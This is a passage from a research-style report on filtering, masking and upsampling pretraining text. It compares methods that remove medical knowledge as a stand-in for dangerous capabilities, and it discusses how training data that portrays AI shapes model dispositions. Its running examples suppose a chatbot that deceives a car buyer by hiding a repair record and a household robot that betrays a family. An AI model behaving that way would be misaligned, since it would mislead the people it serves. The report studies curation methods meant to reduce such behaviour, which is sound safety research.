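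Losing good text matters more when a developer is short of text, and even text that looks poor can be useful. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five standard quality filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The filters kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of various sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version, often repeating the data many times. Small models did better on filtered text. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted three other collections of text better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. A model of that size even gained from extra documents whose words were in random order.

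The filters in these experiments removed documents for low quality rather than for their subject, and the advantage of not filtering appeared only after a lot of training. Mohri and colleagues estimate that leaving a pool of 240 trillion tokens unfiltered would become the best choice only at about 10³⁰ computing operations. Still, if large models can learn from shuffled words, coherent posts about rust and insurance are probably worth keeping.

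### Filtering medicine out of a model

Rathi and Radford used their medical classifiers to compare dropping documents, masking and placeholders. They wanted the models to keep their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models they could train, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities to measure.

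In one experiment, the researchers varied the threshold of the classifiers that flag medical text, so that filtering removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At each setting, they trained a model with 521 million parameters and measured its loss (prediction error) on medical and biology articles. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering. The token classifier can keep a biology paragraph in a medical page and remove a medical paragraph from a biology page.

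The advantage grew with model size. Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the model with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 with placeholders and about 30 with document filtering.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes. The researchers gave each model training text in proportion to its size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, which is smaller than any model in the comparison. The 7,000 figure is therefore probably an extrapolation, but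 the gap between the methods is too large to be explained by extrapolation error.

Prediction loss may overstate how well masking works, because masking acts on that loss directly, so the researchers also had the largest models answer questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to random guessing. On other subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering. Token filtering made free-form answers to health questions at least ten times less likely to be correct, while document filtering had a milder effect.

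Botulism is an illness usually caused by contaminated food. In the sample answers about how adults get it, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model trained without the medical documents still linked it to food poisoning, but got the details wrong.

Rathi and Radford's filter was about ten times less effective when they began masking 40% of the way through training than when they masked throughout. A developer who filters only the midtraining data, which comes near the end of training, would probably lose much of the benefit.

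### When the labels are wrong

Even the best token classifier in these experiments disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random, so that the filter kept some medical tokens and removed some ordinary ones. A small increase in errors made the filter much less effective when errors were rare, but did less additional damage when they were already common.

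This is a concern for AI portrayal, where even careful annotators are likely to disagree and the labels may be worse from the start.

The researchers found that lowering the threshold partly solves this problem. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text, along with a large part of everything else. A big enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains, so the trade-off between forgetting medicine and keeping other knowledge improves with more computing power. However, filtering this aggressively makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

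Lowering the threshold suits a developer who wants a model to know nothing about a subject. It is less suitable for one who wants a model to expect good behaviour from AI, because it would also remove neutral and favourable passages, including the defence of the chatbot. Tice and colleagues' broad word list may already have removed such passages.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Developers often want a model to decline questions on a dangerous subject, but a model that has never read about the subject might not recognize it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then giving them new examples of both.

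| Training text | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens replaced by placeholders | Twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens masked | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Medical documents dropped | Only slightly above its rate for ordinary requests | Nearly as common as for health questions |

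Removing medical tokens didn't stop a model from learning when to refuse, and placeholders made this easier to learn. The researchers think the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Their evidence is that token-filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

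Telling good AI behaviour from bad means making distinctions within a subject, like telling neurology from infectious disease, rather than recognizing the subject as a whole, like recognizing medicine. A model that had never read about AI could learn to treat the whole subject as unfamiliar. It might then struggle to distinguish a chatbot that hides a repair record from one that recommends an inspection.

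### How quickly the knowledge comes back

A filter does little against misuse if someone can restore the missing knowledge with a little extra training. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. Their baseline was RMU, which scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, relearning medicine took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after masking and 13 times as many after placeholders. Relearning therefore took nearly nine times as many tokens after placeholders as after document filtering, and twice as many after masking.

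Glarou and Jaggi found a smaller advantage when they repeated the comparison with placeholders in their own work on medicine. The losses in this table are relative to an unfiltered model, so a negative number means the filtered model predicts general text better.

| Parameters | Tokens to relearn, document filtering | Tokens to relearn, token filtering | Ratio | General loss, document filtering | General loss, token filtering |
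|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 1.26 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1.51 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1.50 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2.16 | −0.02 | +0.06 |

Part of the difference between the two studies may come from the document filters. Glarou and Jaggi set theirs to catch 99% of medical documents, while Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the best F-score. With that rule, Glarou and Jaggi's filter would have missed 15% of medical documents. Their models were also smaller, and the advantage of token filtering was largest for their largest model.

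Token filtering led to higher general loss than document filtering, but the measurement favours document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi measured general loss on held-out pages that had passed the document filter, which closely resemble the pages the document-filtered models trained on. These pages can still contain a stray medical paragraph. Token filtering hides such paragraphs during training, so some of its extra loss may just reflect the ignorance of medicine it was meant to produce.

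Token filtering also did worse on general exam questions at every size, and worse still on biology, so the choice of test pages can't explain everything. However, it suppressed medicine much more strongly, raising the loss on medical questions by 2.4 to 3.0, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 for document filtering. The two filters therefore weren't set to equal strength, and the result is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering does less harm to biology for the same loss on medical text.

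All these amounts are small in absolute terms. Even in the best case for token filtering, relearning took 230,000 tokens, about the length of twelve car threads. Someone with the model's weights and a modest collection of medical papers could undo the effect of any of these filters on this measure.

### What a masked passage can still teach

Masked text stays in the model's context, so the model can still learn from it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, point out that training uses a token both as a prediction target and as context for later tokens. Masking affects only its use as a target.

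To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced about 10% of the tokens in the training text with wrong ones. Some replacements were random, while others were plausible words chosen by a small language model. For example, the last word of "the car had never been in an accident" might be replaced with "Tuesday" at random, or with "auction" as a plausible word. The researchers used the wrong tokens only as targets for prediction, only as context, or as both, and measured how well the models predicted clean text.

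Random tokens did more damage than plausible ones as targets, but plausible tokens did more as context, and the context result held for several models and training lengths. Even when the researchers knew exactly which tokens were wrong, masking them didn't reduce the damage from plausible replacements. Flagging them as unreliable in the input undid about 40% of that damage.

A well-written story about a treacherous robot is plausible text, so masking may leave some of its influence in place. But the comparison is loose, because the story isn't an error that spoils the sentences around it, and predicting clean text less accurately is different from tending to behave badly.

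Work on toxic language bears more directly on behaviour. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. A classifier scored each sentence, and the researchers masked those that scored as definitely or possibly toxic.

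Ordinary training on the same documents made the model write noticeably more toxic text. The model trained with masking wrote much less of it, yet its internal representations separated toxic from harmless comments better. A model that received only the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve at recognizing toxicity. The advantages of masking persisted after instruction tuning.

If the same pattern holds for AI, masking the complaint could help a model recognize a deceptive chatbot without making the model more likely to act like one. Masking would then be preferable to placeholders for portrayals of AI, even though placeholders worked better for medicine.

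In another experiment in the same paper, Wang and colleagues trained models on documents about invented people and things, but prevented the models from learning to produce the names. The models could still answer questions about those people and things. This is a success for a developer worried about copyright, but it also means that masking doesn't keep information out of a model. If the novel's treacherous robot were called Wren, a model might never learn to write the masked scenes, yet still learn from the rest of the book what Wren had done.

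*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) directly tests how masking a special marker token affects misbehaviour. The researchers placed the token throughout the midtraining text and compared two versions of a model that differed only in whether training masked it. With masking, the model learned to read the marker but never to write it. After further training on risky advice, this version was markedly safer in ordinary use than the other. The paper describes the reason as poorly understood. The experiment masked a marker rather than the harmful text, so it supports flagging passages more than masking stories.

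### Cleaning lines and rewriting passages

Some developers already remove parts of pages to improve quality. CORTEX drops weak sentences from Chinese web pages, and *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) describes a similar method for lines of English text. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the lines in a sample of FineWeb. Another OpenAI model grouped the labels into categories, and the researchers trained an encoder to apply these categories to a corpus of about 10 billion tokens. GPT-2 models trained on the cleaned text scored higher on a test of everyday reasoning than models trained on the original, even with up to 25% less data.

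The method could help with AI labels because it shows that labelling parts of pages is practical for billions of tokens. The results are weaker evidence that the filter removed the right lines, since the researchers left a comparison with random removal for future work. Menus and cookie notices are also easy to remove because nothing else on the page depends on them. But the defence of the chatbot depends on the complaint, so a line filter that removed only the complaint would leave a reply to an accusation that is no longer on the page.

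Rewriting could avoid such gaps. A language model could change the complaint so that the chatbot reveals the repair record and the buyer thanks it. But the defence would then answer an accusation nobody had made, so the model would also have to change the defence and any later replies that mention it.

Yuan and colleagues measured a simple version of this problem by having a language model continue a human text for 32 tokens and then returning to the original human words. The more the model favoured its most likely next words, the harder it became to predict the first human word after the insertion. Even random tokens disturbed the human text less than generated text did. The model couldn't see the human text that followed, so a rewriting model that reads the whole page should do better. Still, a rewritten passage can look fluent by itself but fit badly with the page around it, so a developer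 should check both each rewritten passage and the text after it.

### From medicine to the behaviour of AI

Rathi and Radford only hypothesize that their results extend to stories about misaligned AI, which may be harder to remove than medical facts. If a filter hides a drug's name and dose, the rest of the sentence contains little that would help someone prescribe it.

Hiding one sentence may not remove a portrayal of an AI. Suppose a car buyer's complaint reads: "I asked the chatbot about accidents. It said there were none. The garage later showed me the repair record, and the chatbot had a copy all along." A token classifier could hide "It said there were none", but the reader would still learn that the chatbot had the record and that the buyer found out about it from someone else. A model may be able to infer the same. To remove the portrayal, the filter has to hide the whole episode.

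For the car thread, this means working with posts instead of single tokens, which still keeps the other 19,000 tokens. Long fiction is harder. If a robot gains a family's trust over ten chapters and betrays it in the eleventh, the earlier kindness is part of the deception. Hiding only the betrayal might leave the model with ten chapters of a kind robot, or with a family that hates it for no apparent reason in chapter twelve. The whole story may teach the disposition, so the developer may have to either keep or drop the entire book.

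Text outside the AI passages could also shape how a model behaves. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds text related to a subject, and that some unrelated text may also build an ability. The car thread has many stories of dealers who lie to make a sale. A model later used as a sales assistant might learn as much from these stories as from the chatbot, but a filter for AI text would leave them in.

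Earlier research on toxicity is another reason to doubt that the medical results carry over in full. Rathi and Radford cite studies in which models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognizing toxicity and harder to train to respond to it properly. They say the results differ from those in medicine because a filtered model has still been trained on the words in a toxic sentence, only in harmless contexts, so the words aren't unfamiliar to it. The same is true of AI misconduct, because words like "lied", "refused" and "record" appear on all kinds of pages, and a filter for AI stories would barely change how familiar they are.

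To directly compare ways of filtering the same AI passages, developers could train one model on the full corpus and others on versions that drop the pages, put placeholders over whole passages, mask whole passages, or put placeholders over only the words that a classifier links to misconduct. They could then ask every model Tice and colleagues' questions, before and after post-training. If hiding a few words changed the answers as much as hiding the whole passage, the medical results would probably be a good guide. If only hiding whole passages worked, token filtering would be too fine-grained for this purpose. If dropping the page worked better than both, either the surrounding text matters or the classifier is missing much of the AI text on those pages. Developers could check for missed text by having people read a sample of the pages.

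## Repeating or adding text when only a fragment is relevant

A developer can also use labels to upsample text that portrays AI well, which means making it a larger part of training. The simplest way is to add extra copies of a page to the corpus. This works well for a short page that is entirely about AI, but most of a long page may be about something else, and each extra copy repeats that text too.

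Tice and colleagues upsampled by adding new synthetic documents about AI rather than repeating web pages. The other experiments in this section, on repeating, weighting and rewriting text, concern general web text, code, mathematics and medicine, and none measures AI portrayal.

### The arithmetic of extra copies

If a page has *L* tokens and a fraction *f* of them is relevant, then *r* extra copies of the page add *rfL* relevant tokens and *r*(1 − *f*)*L* irrelevant ones. The table gives the results for four extra copies.

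| What the developer repeats | AI tokens added | Other tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| The whole car thread | 4,000 | 76,000 |
| The two chatbot posts, with 500 tokens of context on each side | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| The whole family novel | 6,000 | 474,000 |
| The robot scene, with 500 tokens of context on each side | 6,000 | 4,000 |

Copying a whole page doesn't change the share of its text that is about AI. In the invented corpus of 100 pages, 4.5% of the tokens are about AI. Adding four copies of every page that mentions AI would raise that to only 5.9%, and no number of copies could raise it above 6.4%, the share of AI text on those pages. Repeating just the AI passages four times, with the same 500 tokens of context around those in threads, would raise it to 17%.

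At the scale of a real training run, repeating whole pages adds a lot of irrelevant text. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion synthetic tokens to 500 billion tokens of pretraining text. Adding 5 billion tokens about AI by repeating pages like the car thread would also add 95 billion tokens about other things. If the length of the run is fixed, those 100 billion tokens would replace a fifth of the text the model would otherwise be trained on. Extracts that are half context would take up only 10 billion tokens.

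### Four ways to give a fragment more weight

Besides repeating the page or an extract, a developer can give the relevant tokens more weight in the training loss or have a language model write new documents based on them. The weighting works like loss masking, except that the developer multiplies the loss on the chosen tokens by a number greater than 1 instead of by 0.

Giving the chatbot posts a weight of 5 and everything else a weight of 1 makes them count as much as they would with four extra copies. Their share of the thread's total weight rises from 5% to 21% (5,000 / 24,000).

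| Method | What the model reads | What else gains weight | What happens to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the page | The whole thread five times, 100,000 tokens | Every other post | The model reads the mislabelled text, and the rest of its page, five times |
| Repeat the passage with context | The thread once and the extract four times, 28,000 tokens | The posts next to the passage | The model reads the mislabelled passage and its neighbours five times |
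| Raise the loss | The thread once, 20,000 tokens | Nothing directly | The mislabelled tokens count five times |
| Write new documents | The thread once, plus the new documents | The writing model's style, assumptions and mistakes | The error can spread to every new document, in different words |

Weighting and repetition differ in timing. Five copies of a page in the same training step would have the same effect as one copy with a weight of 5 on every token. If the copies are spread through training, they influence the model at five different stages rather than all at once, as a weighted passage does.

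The methods differ most when a favourable passage is next to an unfavourable one. Suppose the developer wants to promote only the defence of the chatbot. Repeating the thread four more times adds 2,000 tokens of defence and 2,000 tokens of complaint. An extract with 500 tokens of context on each side has the same problem, because the 500 tokens before the defence are the complaint. Without that context, the post is about an unnamed "it". Weighting avoids both problems because the developer can give the defence a weight of 5 and leave the complaint at 1, or mask the complaint, while keeping both in the model's context. New documents can describe a chatbot that recommends an inspection without mentioning the accusation.

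Removing every hostile sentence may not produce the best extract, though. Tice and colleagues note that their documents about well-behaved AI often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it. Some mention of bad behaviour may be part of what makes such text useful.

Sarcasm shows how a labelling error can multiply. If a classifier labels "Finally, a machine you can trust" as favourable, repetition exposes the model to an insult five times. A writing model that relied on the label might instead produce sincere praise, which would do no harm here. But if the classifier had mislabelled the robot car wash as an AI, the writing model might invent an intelligent machine that the thread never described.

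### How many repeats are useful

For several years, the standard reference on repeated text was Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters. Their largest model, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, ended with only 0.5% higher loss than the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They summarize the value of repetition as

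effective tokens = *U* + *U R*\* (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*)),

where *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of extra passes, and *R*\* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four extra passes are worth about 3.5 passes over fresh text, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 15.

Muennighoff and colleagues always repeated the whole dataset, rather than one passage amid text that appears once. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that extra passes can make a model worse, which the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues doesn't allow for. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes over web text. When they could compare a repeated run with a single pass over the same text, the repeated run ended with a higher loss about a quarter of the time.

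A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. Repeated tokens were worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones after about 2.7 × (*D*/*N*)^0.24 passes, where *D* is the number of training tokens and *N* the number of parameters. That is four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. Tice and colleagues pretrained on about 72 tokens per parameter, for which the formula gives seven or eight passes, but their model was about 19 times as large as the largest one the formula is based on.

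*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* by Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) has the design closest to upsampling AI text. They took a small set of text on one subject, equal to 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the training budget, and included it one to seven times. They filled the rest of the budget with web text that appeared only once, then measured how well the model predicted new text on the chosen subject. The best number of passes was about five for mathematics and lower for code, Wikipedia and medicine. This number hardly depended on how much unique text they had, so a developer could use a small sample and a small model to look for the best number for AI passages.

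These two recent studies disagree on which text tolerates repetition best. Li and colleagues found that subjects whose text was easier to predict benefited from more passes. Chai and Xiong found that results deteriorated faster for sources with a less varied mix of tokens, above all code, when they were repeated too often. The studies measure difficulty differently, and a developer can't use either measure to decide how often to repeat forum posts about chatbots.

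Too much repetition of a small set can also harm the model generally. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues drew 10% of the training tokens from a pool of repeated documents and varied the size of the pool. Intermediate pool sizes did the most harm. For a 344-million-parameter model, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times, which resulted in a loss no better than that of a model trained without repetition on 67% of the compute.

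The number of repeats that did the most harm fell as models grew. Extrapolating the fitted trend to the 6.9 billion parameters of Tice and colleagues' models gives about eight repeats, which is close to what a developer might choose. But the extrapolation covers a twentyfold increase in size, and Chudnovsky and colleagues caution against treating the formula as an exact prediction for very large models. Repeated AI passages would also probably make up much less than 10% of training.

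The spacing of the copies also matters. Chai and Xiong compared spreading repeats across training with showing the model each block of text several times in a row. Consecutive repeats raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, while reshuffling the blocks between passes changed it by less than 0.01. In a separate test with the same total amount of repetition, repeating more text fewer times was slightly better than repeating less text more often. These results suggest collecting many different AI passages, repeating each a few times and spreading out the copies.

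Developers repeat text in production, but the published schemes apply to whole documents or sources. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, aims for at most six passes over any source in a run of 1 trillion tokens. *K2-V2* (2025) gives web documents weights of 3 to 10 if copies appeared elsewhere in the crawl, on the theory that people copy good text. If six websites had copied the car thread, this rule would give extra weight to all 40 of its chunks.

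### Evidence on weighting and rewriting

Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that training on selected tokens helps. They fine-tuned seven language models on mathematics, code and medicine, and masked any token that had little influence on the model's reasoning, taught it nothing new or was unrelated to the task. Accuracy improved by up to 13.3% in mathematics and 13.7% in medicine compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

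Masking some tokens gives the others a larger share of the loss, so it is related to upsampling. However, Yang and colleagues never raised a token's weight above 1. They also worked with question-and-answer data, where each token's purpose is much clearer than on a forum page.

Under one of their rules, the model has nothing new to learn from a token if it already gives that token a probability above 95%. At 95%, the loss on a token is about 0.05, compared with 2.3 at 10%, so multiplying the smaller loss by five still produces very little training signal. Weighting therefore has the most effect on words the model considers unlikely. In the complaint, those could be the make of the car as easily as the chatbot's lie.

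Extracts and rewritten text change what the model reads, so their quality depends on more than the label. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) indirectly supports concentrating on the densest text. Models with 350 million parameters did better after 3.6 passes over a selected German subset than after one pass over more varied text. But the selection kept whole documents, so the study doesn't show whether a passage works better without the rest of its page.

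*LM-mixup* (2025) is closer to the problem of fragments. It used a language model to merge several low-quality examples into one richer text for instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests. Training on the merged examples worked better than changing how often the originals appeared, which the paper attributes to the originals being incomplete and fragmented. A developer could similarly combine ten brief forum accounts of helpful chatbots into one article. A high share of the article would be relevant, but it would introduce connections that none of the ten writers had made.

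The new documents need their own labels. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia reverses the FineWeb-Edu quality classifier's decision on about 7% of them. An AI portrayal classifier could be just as sensitive to style, approving a polished account of a deceptive chatbot or rejecting a clumsy account of an honest one. It makes sense to have people check a sample of the rewritten text against the original passages.

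A new document also takes more compute to produce than a copy, because a language model has to write it. The extra compute may be manageable if the documents are added late in training. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI during a final 1 billion tokens of training, a tenth of what they had used throughout pretraining. After post-training, the model chose the misaligned answer on 15% of the article questions, close to the 13% from adding such documents throughout.

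### Where training sequences cut the page

Training code usually joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of fixed length. Tice and colleagues used sequences of 2,048 tokens in pretraining and 16,384 in midtraining.

If the cuts fall at random, the chance of one landing inside the 1,000-token chatbot passage is 49% with the shorter sequences and 6% with the longer ones. For the novel's 1,500-token robot scene, the chances are 73% and 9%. If a cut separates the complaint from the defence, the model can't use the earlier text to resolve what "it" refers to.

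If the developer cuts the corpus into sequences once and replays them, a passage that is split will be split at the same point in every copy. If the developer instead shuffles and joins the documents again for each pass, the cuts move, and the passage has about a 97% chance of appearing whole at least once in five copies, even with 2,048-token sequences.

Splitting pages into sequences also weakens the case for repeating a whole page to preserve context. At 2,048 tokens, about nine in ten of the thread's sequences contain no AI text, so repeating them gives the chatbot posts no extra context. The problem is worse for the novel, because even a 16,384-token sequence can't include both Wren's introduction in the first chapter and the scene in chapter 20 where Wren saves a child. Training on five copies would repeat the rescue five times, each time without the introduction.

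An extract can solve this if the developer chooses the context instead of taking a fixed number of tokens on each side. For Wren, one added sentence identifying Wren as the family's household robot would be more useful than 500 tokens about the rising water. For the defence, a one-line summary of the complaint would identify the chatbot without repeating the whole accusation. The extract should also fit in one sequence and start at its beginning. The chatbot posts and their context total 2,000 tokens, which just fits in a 2,048-token sequence.

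Another option is to cut the document into sequences first, then label them and repeat only those with AI text. If the whole chatbot passage falls in one 2,048-token sequence, four extra copies add 4,000 AI tokens and 4,192 other tokens, almost the same as the extract. This is easy to automate, but it can't restore a missing explanation.

Longer sequences make cuts through short passages less common. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model that used 16,384-token sequences throughout pretraining. At that length, a forum reply is much more likely to be in the same sequence as the post it answers, but a character's introduction many chapters earlier still falls outside the sequence.

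### Why removal and repetition need different thresholds

Developers usually need high recall when they remove text. A missed passage stays in the corpus, where the model can still learn from it, whereas a false alarm usually removes only one harmless passage, and similar text probably exists elsewhere. When developers repeat text, they usually need high precision, because each wrongly flagged passage is repeated too. A missed passage in this case stays in the corpus and is as useful as it would have been without upsampling.

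Suppose a corpus has 1,000 hostile and 1,000 favourable AI passages, and the developer has a classifier for each kind. Each classifier has 95% recall and 40% precision at a low threshold, and 50% recall and 95% precision at a high one. The developer removes the flagged hostile passages and adds four copies of each flagged favourable passage.

| Threshold | Hostile passages left after removal | Other passages removed by mistake | Favourable copies added | Wrong copies added |
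|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 1,425 | 3,800 | 5,700 |
| High | 500 | 26 | 2,000 | 104 |

The low threshold works well for removal, but 60% of the copies it adds are wrong. Some of those could be hostile passages that the classifier misread. The high threshold gives clean copies but leaves half the hostile passages in place. Glarou and Jaggi apply the same logic to medical documents, using a low threshold for removal and a high one for reuse.

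The exceptions depend on how much text the developer has. If favourable passages are very rare, a slightly lower threshold may be better than repeating the same few passages dozens of times. If removal would take out most of a small corpus, a higher threshold may be better, even though it will miss some passages that should be removed.

Graded repetition, where better text gets more copies, needs a classifier that ranks text reliably across its whole range of scores, not only around two thresholds. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, found that repeating better web documents more often than weaker ones beat keeping only the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% and repeating those equally. Reflection AI, which also repeats text by quality tier, points out the need for reliable ranking. On about 100 test documents ranked by the company's own judge model, the rank correlation with the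 judge was 0.37 for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 0.88 for the company's own. A portrayal classifier could similarly separate good behaviour from bad well enough for filtering but be poor at deciding which passages should get two copies and which should get five.

Page-level labels don't give the developer this choice. If one label marks pages with any hostile passage and another marks pages with any favourable one, the car thread qualifies for both removal and repetition. With stored passage positions and scores, the developer could remove or mask passages that score above a low threshold for hostility, repeat only those that score above a high threshold for good behaviour, and keep exactly one copy of the rest, including the thread's 38 chunks about cars.
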